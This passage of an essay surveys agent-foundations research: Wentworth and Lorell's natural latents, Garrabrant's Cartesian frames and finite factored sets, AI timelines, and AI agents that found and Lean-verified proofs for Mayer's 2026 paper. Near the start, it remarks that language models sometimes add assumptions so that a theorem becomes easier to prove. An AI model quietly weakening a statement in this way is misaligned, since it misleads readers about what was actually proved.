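Lorell hadn't examined the argument's internal steps very carefully, and didn't write it out in prose, considering it too ugly for anyone to read. The computer's check makes this less worrying, but it can't show that the formal statement means what its author intended. Language models sometimes add assumptions that make a theorem easier to prove. However, a reader had already formalized the same conjecture without AI, and showed with a little extra code that Lorell's proof also proved that version. Another reader had spent about three weeks trying to get Claude Fable to prove the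 conjecture, but gave up after the model had found and repaired dozens of flaws in its own work.

Other people quickly lowered the constant. One used Claude Fable to reduce it to 698, and a later proof lowered it to 96. Lorell had estimated from numerical tests that the best possible value was about 1.838, but another contributor then found that it had to be at least 1.948.

The coin flips show why the size of C matters. The exact bias has a total stochastic error of 1 bit, so with C = 96 the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 96 bits. A latent that always takes the same value, and so contains no information about the coin, has an error of only 3.4 bits. With C = 2, the theorem would guarantee an error of at most 2 bits, which is lower than the error of either that latent or the first binary digit of the bias. For now, the theorem is informative only when the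 stochastic errors are very small.

A contributor also used GPT-5.6 to prove a version in Lean for any number of observations, with a constant that depends on that number.

Lorell's theorem limits only the sum of the errors, so Γ could in principle be a worse mediator than Λ. In the same discussion, a contributor wanted the stronger guarantee that Γ mediates at least as well as Λ, with redundancy errors at most a fixed multiple of Λ's. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample, which its user posted. In it, X₁ is a fair random bit and X₂ is a copy of X₁ that is wrong 10% of the time. Λ reveals X₁ on a random 1% of occasions and is otherwise blank.

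| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy errors combined (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Λ, which reveals X₁ 1% of the time | 0.526 | 0.005 |
| A constant | 0.531 | 0 |
| A copy of X₁ | 0 | 0.469 |

The constant is a slightly worse mediator than Λ, so it doesn't qualify. The copy is the best deterministic latent that qualifies, and its redundancy error is 100 times Λ's. This ratio grows without limit as Λ reveals X₁ less often. This doesn't conflict with Lorell's theorem, because the copy's total error is lower than Λ's.

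The contributor accepted the counterexample and started looking at a weaker version. The contributor had enjoyed the challenge but didn't think the problem was especially important for research on natural abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell had felt badly held up by the problem in 2025 but had mostly moved on to other questions by the end of that year.

### What the theory leaves out

In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth wrote that natural latents were arguably the only rigorous foothold so far on the core problem of abstraction. He also listed what they don't yet explain about the physical world:

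- Representation: the theory identifies which information has to pass between parts of a system, but says little about the form it should take. Wentworth would like to know why circuit diagrams, dependency graphs and most other technical drawings consist of boxes joined by lines, and whether this format suits every high-level description.
- High-level laws: natural latents might pick out the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as the variables to use, but they don't give the law that relates them.
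- Sampling: a good summary of a room should help someone generate a realistic example of one small patch of it. The patch has to fit its surroundings at the boundary, and Wentworth and Lorell don't know how to generate a realistic boundary.

They understand even less about how a neural network comes to represent such quantities. Wentworth thinks singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how the geometry of a model's possible settings affects learning, is probably a necessary tool. A commenter objected that the theory in its basic form describes a learner that considers every possible setting of the network, whereas real training makes small local changes. Local training will almost never find a solution whose 1,000 parts are useful only when all of them are in place, but it can find the parts one group at a time if each group of 50 helps a little on its own. A network could therefore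 fail to learn a concept that is natural in Wentworth's sense because it has no way to learn it gradually.

### Too many latents

Another difficulty is that the theorem assumes someone has already chosen the observations. *Natural Latents*, an earlier post with the same main title, uses the general properties of dogs as an example of a natural latent between individual dogs. Adragna, who studied the hypothesis as a Dovetail fellow, pointed out that the same reasoning applies to every subset of the dogs. Twenty dogs form more than a million groups of two or more, and the members of each group share some information. Most of these groups are useless as concepts, and a researcher can't use the definition to predict which ones an advanced AI system would learn.

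Soares had predicted this problem in 2023. Wentworth and Lorell have partly answered it by using natural latents to select particular ways of clustering objects. A commenter on the August 2025 proof suggested preferring latents that an observer can recover from many different small sets of observations. "Dog" would then rank above whatever three particular dogs have in common, because an observer can recover the general concept from any dog. This additional rule seems sensible, but the translation theorem gives no reason to expect other minds to follow it.

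### How much progress this is

Several commenters on the 2025 update thought that natural latents had achieved little. One guessed that at least 10,000 people, or perhaps nearer 1,000, had contributed as much to the understanding of concepts as Wentworth and Lorell. If so many contributions of this size have left most of the questions open, one more is unlikely to be close to a final theory. Another commenter, who had stopped following the research in detail in mid-2024, asked for concrete evidence that it would help anyone direct an AI system toward a goal.

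The second commenter nevertheless rejected the comparison with 10,000 others and ranked Wentworth third among thinkers on the philosophy of alignment, after Yudkowsky and Douglas Hofstadter. But the commenter was mainly praising Wentworth's essays, and wasn't sure the mathematics was significantly useful.

The critics are right that the theorem covers a small part of what people mean by a concept. But it is a precise result about translation, which the programme lacked in 2023, and it still holds even though a proof its authors had thought essential failed. Its practical value is still unknown, because nobody in this exchange could cite a case in which researchers had used natural latents to find a previously unknown concept inside a trained network.

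Shallow Review lists natural latents alongside another formal theory, Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts*, and a post about it by Demski. The catalogue groups this work under the aim of explaining how minds learn concepts, how concepts organize a mind's understanding, and how one collection of concepts can be translated into another. If Eisenstat's theory and Wentworth and Lorell's picked out the same concepts in cases that neither was designed for, this would be some evidence that both describe something real.

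## Cartesian frames and finite factored sets

Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem applies only after someone has decided how to divide part of the world into observations. Garrabrant's two formal languages describe such divisions. Cartesian frames, introduced in 2020, divide the world into an agent and its environment. Finite factored sets, introduced in 2021, divide it into variables and can sometimes show which variables come before others.

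### Options, environments and worlds

Let W be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible states of the environment, and a function that takes an option a and a state e and returns a world, written a · e. If the sets are finite, the frame is a table with a row for each option and a column for each state.

In the talk slides *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) uses the example of an agent that decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather.

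| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |

The four entries are the possible worlds. A property of the world is a set of worlds, so "the agent has an umbrella" is {ur, us}. Four definitions describe how an agent relates to a property S:

- The agent can ensure S if at least one row lies entirely inside S.
- It can prevent S if at least one row lies entirely outside S.
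- It can control S if it can both ensure and prevent it.
- It can observe S if, for any two options, it also has an option that gives the same result as the first whenever the resulting world is in S, and the same result as the second whenever it isn't.

This agent can ensure that it has an umbrella, and therefore anything that follows from having one, such as staying dry ({ur, us, ns}). It can prevent {nr}, the world in which it gets wet. It controls only whether it has an umbrella, since no row is entirely rainy or entirely sunny. It can't observe rain either, because it has no option to "take the umbrella if it rains and leave it if it doesn't".

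An agent that sees the weather first has two more rows.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |
| Umbrella only if it rains | ur | ns |
| Umbrella only if it is sunny | nr | us |

Now the agent can observe rain, and it can also control whether its umbrella suits the weather, which is the set {ur, ns}. All four rows have the same mathematical status. The last two can be seen as complicated policies made out of the first two, but one could equally say that the agent's basic choice is whether to match the weather, and that always carrying an umbrella is the complicated policy.

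Cartesian frames define an agent without specifying its inputs and outputs. An output is something the agent can control, and an input is something it can make its choices depend on. This avoids having to decide, for example, whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words.

The definitions sometimes give odd results. In a third version of the example, a meteor may hit the Earth before the agent is born. The agent controls nothing, because every row contains the meteor world, but it can still ensure that it has an umbrella if no meteor strikes. It can also "observe" the meteor, although the agent never exists in the meteor world. Its choices make no difference there, so it trivially meets the condition for observing.

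### Why an agent can't control what it observes

In a Cartesian frame, an agent cannot both control and observe whether it has an umbrella. If it controlled this, it would have an option a₀ that always leads to having an umbrella and an option a₁ that never does. If it also observed this, it would have a third option that gives the same result as a₁ when it has an umbrella and the same result as a₀ when it doesn't. This third option cannot exist, because it would leave the agent without an umbrella whenever the agent has one, and with an umbrella whenever it doesn't.

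The same argument works for any property, provided that the environment has at least one possible state. For an agent to observe a property, each column of the table must contain only worlds where the property holds or only worlds where it doesn't, so the environment alone must determine whether it holds. An agent that can both ensure and observe a property has no real influence over it, because the property must then hold in every world in the table.

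*Observe* has an unusual meaning in Cartesian frames. A bystander with only one option observes every property, because the definition sets conditions on choices and the bystander has none to make. An agent that chooses the world itself observes only what is true or false in every world. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* acknowledges that this seems backwards, since people would normally call the bystander ignorant and the all-powerful agent all-knowing. The definition covers the use of information in making choices, but not knowledge that a person can't act on.

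### Many frames for one world

Transposing the umbrella table puts the weather in the rows and the umbrella in the columns. The result is an equally valid frame under the definition, with the weather as the agent that controls whether it rains. A frame adds one point of view to a set of worlds, and other frames can add different ones to the same set.

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), a version of the theory for philosophers, gives the example of a corporation. The corporation can be a single agent, or its sales and finance departments can be agents, or each employee can. In the frame for the sales department, the finance department is part of the environment. The same mathematics covers one person at different times. Someone who has made a commitment has fewer options than before, and so counts as a subagent of their earlier self.

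To compare frames over the same worlds, Garrabrant uses pairs of functions called morphisms. A morphism from a frame C to a frame D maps each of C's options a to one of D's options, g(a), and maps each of D's environments f back to one of C's, h(f), so that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f,

where · and ⋆ are the functions that give the resulting worlds in C and D. If a morphism exists, D's agent is at least as powerful as C's. In the philosophers' version, a driver chooses between a seaside road and a highway, and later discovers a country road. The numbers show how much she likes each outcome.

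| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road (new) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

There is a morphism from the two-road frame to the three-road frame, since she can still do everything she could before. There is no morphism back, because the smaller table contains no 6. Her guaranteed result has risen from 5 to 6.

Frames can also describe the world in more or less detail. Merging the umbrella worlds into just "wet" and "dry" turns the first row into "dry, dry" and the second into "wet, dry". The agent without a forecast can still ensure it stays dry, but it no longer controls anything, because it can't guarantee getting wet. Control therefore depends partly on how finely someone describes the outcomes. Garrabrant and his co-authors hoped to apply this to a problem raised by the decision theorist Leonard Savage, who asked what guarantees that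 the best act in a simplified description is still the best in a more detailed one.

This means that nobody has to find the single correct boundary between the program that cools an office building and the building itself. One frame can treat the program as the agent and the caretaker as part of its environment, and another can do the reverse. People can study the choice of boundary, but each frame still separates agent from environment completely and takes the agent's options as given. The theory doesn't explain how a physical object comes to have options, or which of the many possible frames describes something that deserves to be called an agent.

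Frames are mathematically identical to Chu spaces, which mathematicians had already studied, so the new part is the interpretation and the questions it suggests. The early theory contained at least one mistake, Garrabrant's claim that an agent who may choose between two games controls exactly the things it could control in one or the other. Ramana Kumar, who also formalized the theory for a proof checker, gave a counterexample in the comments on *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020). In one game, the player can guarantee that a light is on but not that it is off. In another, the player can guarantee only that it is off. The player controls the light in neither game, but does control it if allowed to choose the game. Garrabrant deleted the claim and called the mistake "the danger of 'Trivial' proofs".

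A bigger difficulty was time, which Garrabrant had wanted to derive from the table along with inputs and outputs. A year later he judged that Cartesian frames "mostly" failed to capture a meaningful notion of time, and that his newer theory, finite factored sets, succeeded.

### Writing a set as a product

The newer theory, finite factored sets, starts with only a set of worlds, such as the four strings 00, 01, 10 and 11, and treats each partition of the set as a question.

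A factorization is a set of questions, called factors, that together describe each world exactly once. Each factor must have at least two possible answers, and every combination of answers must fit exactly one world. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, lists the four factorizations of a four-element set, which for these strings are:

- a single question, "Which string is it?"
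- the first bit and the second bit
- the first bit and whether the bits match
- the second bit and whether the bits match

The two bits and the question of whether they match do not together form a factorization, because four of the eight combinations of answers are contradictory, such as "both bits are 0 and they differ".

A set with a prime number of elements has only the single-question factorization, because the numbers of answers to the questions must multiply to the size of the set. A set of six elements has 61 factorizations, of which one is the single-question factorization and the other 60 arrange the elements in a two-by-three grid. A set of 24 elements has more than 4 × 10²¹. Although the idea is simple, the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences had no entry for these numbers until Garrabrant and his colleagues added one in April 2021.

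A finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorizations. Three definitions then give it a structure in time:

- The history of a question X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors whose answers are enough to answer X.
- X and Y are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.
- X is before Y if every factor in X's history is also in Y's. It is strictly before Y if Y's history also contains something more.

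The histories depend on the factorization.

| Question | History if the factors are the two bits | History if the factors are the first bit and the match |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | First bit | First bit |
| Second bit | Second bit | First bit and match |
| Do they match? | First bit and second bit | Match |

Neither bit is before the other in the middle column, but the first is strictly before the second in the right-hand column. One can think of the factors as independent sources of randomness that become known one at a time. If X is before Y, X is always settled by the time Y is.

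### The fundamental theorem

Garrabrant needed to connect histories with probabilities to find out which factorization fits the world. He first extended the definitions to cases where something is already known. Suppose someone tosses two coins and learns only that they match. The first coin's result now determines the second's, so the first coin's history, given that they match, must contain both coins. Questions X and Y are orthogonal given a third question Z if, for each answer to Z, their histories given that answer share no factor.

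The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets states that X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if

P(x and z) × P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) × P(z)

for all answers x, y and z and for every probability distribution P in which the factors are independent. When P(z) isn't zero, this equation is the usual definition of conditional independence.

The proof turns events into polynomials. Write a₀ and a₁ for the two results of the first coin, and b₀ and b₁ for those of the second. Each world becomes a product, and each event becomes the sum of its worlds. The event that anything at all happens is

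a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ + a₁b₁ = (a₀ + a₁)(b₀ + b₁),

which splits into a part for each coin. The event that the coins match is a₀b₀ + a₁b₁, which doesn't split, so knowing that they match ties the coins together. If X and Y are independent under every allowed distribution, the equation above must hold between the polynomials themselves. Polynomials, like whole numbers, break down into irreducible factors in only one way, and Garrabrant uses this to show that the histories can't overlap.

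### Reading time from a table of probabilities

Judea Pearl's theory of causation is the standard way to infer causes from statistics. It represents variables as points in a graph, with arrows from causes to effects. In the example on Garrabrant's slides, the season affects both the rain and a sprinkler, both of which affect whether the pavement is wet, and wet pavement can be slippery. Different graphs imply different patterns of independence between variables, so researchers can sometimes infer from data which way the arrows point.

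Suppose the only data are the probabilities of two bits, X and Y.

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| X = 1 | 81% | 9% | 90% |
| Total | 82% | 18% | 100% |

X and Y are not independent. If they were, the probability that both are 0 would be 10% × 82% = 8.2%, but it is 1%. An arrow from X to Y, an arrow from Y to X, or a hidden common cause would explain this. A causal graph on X and Y alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

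Now let V be the question of whether X and Y differ.

| | X and Y match | X and Y differ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| X = 1 | 9% | 81% | 90% |
| Total | 10% | 90% | 100% |

Each entry is the product of its row total and column total, so X and V are independent. If this independence reflects the way the world produced the data, then X and V are orthogonal, and the order of X and Y follows:

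1. Anyone who knows Y and V can work out X. Every factor in X's history must therefore be in the history of Y or of V.
2. X and V are orthogonal, so none of X's factors is in V's history. They must all be in Y's, which means that X is before Y.
3. The same argument with X and V exchanged shows that V is also before Y.
4. V can have either answer, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in Y's history but not in X's, so X is strictly before Y.

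The argument holds in every factored set that fits the data, including those with unobserved details. A faulty telegraph line could produce these numbers if X is the bit the operator sends, V is whether the line inverts it, which happens 90% of the time, and Y is the bit that arrives.

Garrabrant's other worked example adds a third bit, Z. X and V each give some information about Z, but none to someone who already knows Y, and Y alone doesn't determine Z. From these assumptions he proves that X is before Y and Y is before Z. One factored set that fits has 12 worlds, although an observer can tell only eight apart. Its third factor has three possible answers: "Z is 0", "Z is 1" and "Z copies Y". This factor could describe a second stretch of telegraph line that sometimes gets stuck.

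### Which variables count, and which coincidences

The conclusion about X and Y depends on V, which wasn't one of the original variables. Given all three variables, Pearl's method would reach the same conclusion, with arrows from X and V into Y. A critic could therefore say that the new theory gains its advantage only by inventing a variable, and that "whether X and Y differ" isn't a real feature of the world.

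The reply is that choosing X and Y was also an assumption. Someone who had recorded X and V from the start would regard Y as the artificial variable. Garrabrant compares this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose a symbol is either 0 or 1, and either blue or green. One can describe it by its number and colour, or invent the words "bleen", for symbols that are blue and 0 or green and 1, and "grue", for the rest. If number and colour are independent, they are basic in the theory and "bleen" is derived. Likewise, the probabilities in the two-bit example make X and V basic.

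Finite factored sets treat every partition of the set of possible worlds as a variable, so they don't favour any particular variables. Four worlds have 15 partitions, many of which determine one another. Pearl's standard methods can't handle so many deterministic relationships, so anyone using them has to choose a smaller set of variables first. The user of a factored set still has to choose which worlds count as different, but this assumes less than choosing a full list of variables.

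A harder objection is that X and V might be independent by chance. Suppose Y comes first and is 1 with probability 18%. If Y is 0, X is 0 with probability 1/82, and if Y is 1, X is 0 with probability 1/2. These numbers produce the same table, so the data are compatible with Y coming first.

But this requires the three numbers to fit together exactly. If the chance that Y is 1 were 20% and the other two numbers stayed the same, X would be 0 about 10.98% of the time, and the bits would also match about 10.98% of the time. For X and V to be independent, both would have to happen together 1.2% of the time, but they would do so only 0.98% of the time. If X and V come first, however, they are independent whatever their probabilities, so Garrabrant prefers that explanation. Users of causal graphs usually rely on a similar assumption, called faithfulness.

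Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) proved in *Factored Space Models* that if an independence holds throughout some region of the possible probabilities, however small, it must come from separate histories. This strengthened the case for rejecting coincidence, because an accidental independence would have probability zero if the probabilities were drawn at random from a continuous range.

Real probabilities don't always arise this way. If someone tosses two fair coins, the first result is independent of whether the two match, even though the match depends on both coins. If the second coin lands heads 51% of the time, the first result and the match are no longer independent. (The 2024 paper biases the first coin instead, which keeps them independent but makes the second result and the match dependent.) But people make coins and dice as fair as they can, and symmetry gives many natural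 processes equal probabilities.

Garrabrant acknowledged in 2021 that the theory had no reasonable way to handle an example with four equally likely worlds and three variables, X, Y and V. In the example, X is independent of Y and of V, but Y and V together determine X. If both independences count as orthogonality, X's history shares nothing with the history of Y or of V. But because Y and V determine X, everything in X's history must also be in the history of Y or V. X's history would then have to be empty, which is possible only if X never varies.

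Encryption creates the same problem by design. If someone combines a message with perfectly random bits, the coded message is independent of the original, even though the sender computed it from the original. Garrabrant and his co-authors use this example to explain structural independence, their newer name for orthogonality. Two variables are structurally independent if they share no source of randomness, whereas ordinary independence means that neither gives information about the other.

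Exact independence is also hard to establish from data. In the altered example with 20%, a standard test on 1,000 observations would usually fail to detect the dependence between X and V. An analyst would then conclude that X came before Y, when Y actually came first. The theorem is correct, but it requires exact probabilities, and observations provide only estimates.

### Applications to embedded agents

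Garrabrant ended the 2021 paper with a long list of possible applications and warned that some would very likely be dead ends. The applications closest to his original purpose concern agents inside the world they act on.

A new definition of observation uses orthogonality. Let A be the agent's choice, E an event and W everything the agent cares about. The agent observes E if A is orthogonal to whether E happens and, if E doesn't happen, A is orthogonal to W. Such an agent can safely decide as if E were true, because its choice can't affect whether E happens and, if E doesn't happen, can't affect anything it cares about.

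This definition of observation shows which assumption fails in each of two decision problems that infra-Bayesianism also addresses, though it doesn't determine what the agent should choose. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent sees the money but doesn't observe it in this sense, because the predictor's decision to put it there depended on the agent's choice. In counterfactual mugging, the agent has no influence on the coin, but what it would do after heads affects what it receives after tails.

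Another application is to counterfactuals, or what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose the world in the telegraph example is 00, but Y had been 1. The operator might have sent a 1 that the line again left unchanged, giving 11, or the same 0 that the line inverted, giving 01. There is no definite answer because Y depends on two factors, and setting Y to 1 doesn't determine which of them changes. Garrabrant calls a variable counterfactable if its value determines every factor in its history. In this example, X is counterfactable and Y isn't. He adds a weaker condition for cases in which the possible answers differ only in ways nobody cares about. This plausibly explains why some counterfactuals seem clear and others don't.

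The theory might also resolve apparent loops, in which a decision's effects seem to come before the decision. The introduction to AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) gives the example of chess, where a player's guess about the opponent's next move influences the player's own move, which influences the opponent's actual next move. Garrabrant suggests separating the effects from the player's model of them. The model is a less detailed version of the real outcome, and it can come before the decision even though the outcome comes after. Causal graphs have trouble including both, because the model is a function of the outcome, but factored sets can include them easily.

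A finite factored set with two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame that doesn't specify which factor is the agent. With three factors, one factor can represent a subagent and two can represent the larger agent. Finite factored sets therefore keep much of the theory of Cartesian frames and add a notion of time.

### Variables at different levels of detail

Garrabrant published both theories as papers in September 2021. Others then explained and extended factored sets on the forum where he had introduced them. Thomas Kehrenberg worked through small examples in March 2022, and Magdalena Wache published an illustrated introduction that December. Matthias Mayer, who worked on the complexity of sequences in 2026, posted a reformulation in July 2023.

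Wache and Mayer then wrote the 2024 paper with Garrabrant and three others, including Sam Eisenstat and Leon Lang. Eisenstat developed the theory of condensation and had earlier worked out some of the ideas that led to factored sets. Lang had helped write the 2023 review of natural abstractions. Mayer supplied the new formalism and a more elegant proof of the fundamental theorem, and Wache wrote most of the text.

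The paper addresses a problem that matters to Wentworth too, which is how to put a detailed description and a summary into the same model. Suppose that X is the list of energies of all the molecules in a gas, Y is their average, and Z is the reading of a slightly unreliable thermometer that responds to the average. Two independence statements are true:

- To someone who knows the average, the list of energies says nothing more about the thermometer reading.
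- To someone who knows the list, the average says nothing more about the reading, because the list already determines the average.

In any causal graph, these two statements would together mean that the thermometer reading is independent of both the list and the average, which is false. So no graph of the three variables can show exactly the independences that hold. A factored set can show them if its factors are the energies of the individual molecules and the error of the thermometer. Given the list, the average can't vary, so its history is empty and shares no factors with the history of the reading.

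Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to turn any causal graph into a factored set. Each variable gets one factor for every combination of values its direct causes can have. If rain affects whether a pavement is wet, the factors are whether it rains, whether the pavement would be wet if it rained, and whether it would be wet if it didn't. These three factors give eight possible worlds, although an observer sees only the weather and the pavement. The factored set keeps the independences and the order that the graph gave its variables, and it also covers variables that weren't in the graph, such as sums and averages.

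The conversion can make a model much larger. A variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, factors. If the variable itself has two values, each factor doubles the number of worlds. This doesn't affect the theorems, but it rules out any method that lists the worlds one by one.

Causal abstraction, an earlier framework for relating levels of detail, gives each level its own causal model and connects the models with a separate mapping. The approach of Garrabrant and his co-authors is more unified, since it needs only one model for all the levels. But causal abstraction has the advantage of practical use, since researchers have applied it to interpreting neural networks. Garrabrant and his co-authors say they are interested in the same application but don't develop it.

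### Infinitely many factors

The 2021 theorems cover only finite sets, which excludes continuous time and most of physics. Garrabrant expected many of the results to extend to infinite sets, but histories cause a difficulty. In an infinite sequence of coin tosses, changing any finite number of tosses does not affect whether the number of heads is finite. Any set of tosses that is enough to answer that question is therefore still enough after one toss is removed, so there is no smallest such set. If the history contains only the tosses that appear in every such set, it is empty, and the question is orthogonal to itself even though it has two possible answers.

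Garrabrant thought this might be acceptable. By a theorem of Andrey Kolmogorov, a question of this kind about independent tosses has one answer with probability 1, so the answer effectively doesn't vary. Garrabrant still preferred to merge the infinitely many factors into finitely many groups.

*Countably Factored Spaces* instead extends the theory in a way similar to the extension with the empty history. It replaces finite sets with compact metric spaces, a broad class that includes closed intervals of the number line, and allows an infinite list of factors. History, orthogonality and time remain well defined. The 2024 paper still assumes a finite set of worlds, so this extension hasn't become part of the standard theory.

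### What became of the 2021 list

| Hope in 2021 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Handle variables that are functions of each other | Done in the 2024 paper |
| Allow infinitely many factors | Done for a broad class of spaces |
| Define when counterfactuals make sense | Definitions in 2021 and a longer post in 2022 |
| Find out whether a computer can always determine what the data imply about time | Not addressed in the 2024 paper |
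| Infer time quickly from raw data | No algorithm or data analysis in the 2024 paper |
| Describe continuous time and physics | A possible foundation in the work on infinite spaces |
| Infer which mathematical facts depend on which | Obstructed by the problem of equally likely worlds |
| Describe agents, their observations and causal loops | Definitions and sketches from 2021, and a suggestion for future work in 2024 |

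To show that the data do not imply that X is before Y, one needs only a single factored set that fits the data and has a different order. But such a set might be larger than any tried so far, and in 2021 Garrabrant knew of no limit on the size one would have to search. A computer could also look for a proof that the data do imply the order, like the four-step argument above, but it might never find one. Without a size limit or a better method, the search could run forever.

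The philosophical uses of Cartesian frames also began as proposals. The 2021 version for philosophers suggests using frames to study whether rational individuals can form an irrational group. A frame can give a group options that none of its members has alone, so the same standard of rationality can apply to groups and individuals. The paper was meant to give philosophers tools for such questions, and it explains the tools in much more detail than it applies them.

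Only the items about the mathematics itself have led to theorems, while those about agents have mostly remained definitions. The work was motivated by alignment, but its contribution there has been modest. The definitions make some confusing questions more exact, but nobody has yet used them to prove that an agent will behave in a particular way.

Factored sets are now closer to a finished set of results than to an active programme like Kosoy's. The theory has a central theorem with two proofs and a clear advantage over causal graphs when variables determine one another, and a few people have improved its presentation. There is no ordered list of next problems, and the work has no institution to support it, since Garrabrant's team left MIRI in mid-2024. The most likely new users are researchers in causal inference who need to model a system at several levels of detail. These researchers would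 first need an algorithm that works on finite, noisy data.

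## Short timelines and machine-found proofs

All three programmes have a lot of unfinished work, and powerful AI may arrive before they complete it. MIRI stopped supporting agent foundations for this reason in 2024. This lack of time is the strongest objection to slow theory, because it applies even if the mathematics is excellent.

Forecasts vary widely. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts for a broader milestone, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it comes this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

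### Whether the theorists have changed their plans

Wentworth's median estimate for advanced AI was 10 to 15 years away when he set his threshold of 18 to 24 months for changing strategy. In *The Plan*, he explains that he expected even partial progress on foundations to be worth far more than anything else he could do, so a nearer deadline would only change when he stopped working on foundations and used the results he had. If he had learned that AGI was two years away, he would have spent a few more months speeding up his algorithms for extracting abstractions, then applied them to interpretability.

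If "Minimal AGI" is close enough to what Wentworth had in mind, Legg's forecast is already within Wentworth's threshold, and by his rule he should switch now. By the Forecasting Research Institute's medians, he has over 20 years before he should switch.

His emergency plan also assumed that there would be theory to apply. He hoped to have efficient algorithms ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, after which engineers would take over, but in the 2025 update to *The Plan* he was still looking for the next piece of theory. He intends to stay on foundations until very late, without giving a number of months, and his position has changed much less than the forecasts have.

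Kosoy told Petillo that expecting AGI within ten years was "a little extreme", and that AI capable of threatening humanity's existence was probably still multiple decades away. Her later estimate, probably more than 15 years, is compatible with that but allows for an earlier arrival. She thinks regulation only provides more time, which people should use for theory.

Her argument is strong if governments impose a delay, because they would need a way to use the time. It doesn't help much if there is no delay and Legg is right. The theory would then have to develop much faster, and AI systems that can do mathematics are one way that could happen.

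### Mayer's theorem

A problem from Kosoy's own programme shows how this can work. In July 2026 *Stringological sequence prediction II* compared two of her measures of a sequence's complexity: the size Z of its smallest zipline program, which interleaves shorter sequences, and its arithmetic repetition complexity A, the number of equations needed to describe it by copying. For a sequence of length n, Kosoy proved that

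A ≤ 2(∛(2n) + 1) × Z.

For a million symbols, the factor in front of Z is about 254. She asked whether the factor had to grow as fast as the cube root of n, and left this as a "(purely combinatorial) open problem".

Kosoy's polynomial-time prediction algorithm makes at most on the order of A log n mistakes. If A never exceeded Z by more than a power of log n, the algorithm would be guaranteed to make few mistakes on every sequence with a small zipline program. No known polynomial-time predictor has such a guarantee.

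Mayer (2026), in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss*, answered the question in November. Matthias Mayer, who had earlier worked on factored sets, belongs to Kosoy's group, CORAL. The paper proves that

A ≤ 2n^(1/4) × Z

for every sequence, which reduces the factor for a million symbols to about 63. It also proves that no smaller exponent will do. For any exponent c below 1/4, and any large enough length n, some sequence of 0s and 1s has A of at least n^c × Z. The best exponent is therefore 1/4 and not 1/3.

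The difficulty comes from pieces that a zipline program uses more than once. Suppose one piece appears at three different sets of positions in the finished sequence, counting from 0.

| Symbol of the piece | Every 4th position from 0 | Every 2nd position from 1 | Every 4th position from 2 | Earliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Third | 8 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

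The equations can copy only from earlier positions to later ones. The second copy of the piece can take its first symbol from the first copy, but after that the second copy is ahead, so the copying has to go the other way. Each change of direction can require more equations.

A widely spaced copy can lead a more closely spaced one only near the start, at symbol numbers below √n. Kosoy's bound allows at least one equation for every stretch in which some copy leads, however short. The new proof handles the earliest symbols one at a time, which takes fewer equations where many short stretches crowd together. To show that this cannot be improved, the paper constructs a program in which H copies of a piece take turns leading, and fills those stretches with random bits. An equation can hardly ever copy many random bits at once. The construction needs a sequence of length roughly H⁴, so H is about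 n^(1/4).

This rules out one route to a guarantee for zipline programs, though a different predictor might still have one. The worst cases in the proof also have a Z of about √n. Kosoy is most interested in much simpler sequences, whose complexity grows only like a power of log n. Mayer leaves open how large the gap can be in other ranges.

The paper also shows that Z can be far larger than A. Some sequence of 1,048,576 symbols needs fewer than 41 equations but more than 1,600 connections in any zipline program. The two definitions therefore capture different kinds of regularity.

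### Who did the work

The paper has one human author, but AI agents found the constructions and proofs and wrote the Lean code. An appendix describes who did what.

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Posing the question | Kosoy |
| First proof of a gap, with exponent 1/6 | OpenAI's Codex |
| First upper bound of order n^(1/4), apart from a logarithmic factor | OpenAI's Codex |
| First lower bound with an exponent approaching 1/4 | Anthropic's Claude Opus |
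| Simpler proofs, used in the final version | Claude Opus, building on both systems' work |
| Writing the Lean code | Claude agents |
| Checking that the Lean statements match the text | Codex, with Mayer checking the main definitions and theorems |
| Asking for better exponents and simpler proofs, and choosing what to publish | Mayer |

Codex's exponent of 1/6 was already enough to rule out the guarantee Kosoy wanted, because any fixed power of n eventually exceeds every power of log n. Mayer asked for a better exponent anyway, and so got a complete answer to Kosoy's question. He read the main text in full and the appendices for their overall arguments. He also checked some arguments in detail and noticed that one was missing a converse.

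The workflow required agents using one company's models to review work by the other's without seeing the earlier reviews. Codex also carried out four full audits, three of which revealed errors that the agents then corrected. The final Lean code covers all the paper's own definitions, theorems and proof steps, except some comparisons that rely on other people's results.

Checking proofs in Lean is valuable to a programme with few expert readers. Lean would have rejected the faulty proof of the resampling theorem for natural latents.

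### Choosing what to prove

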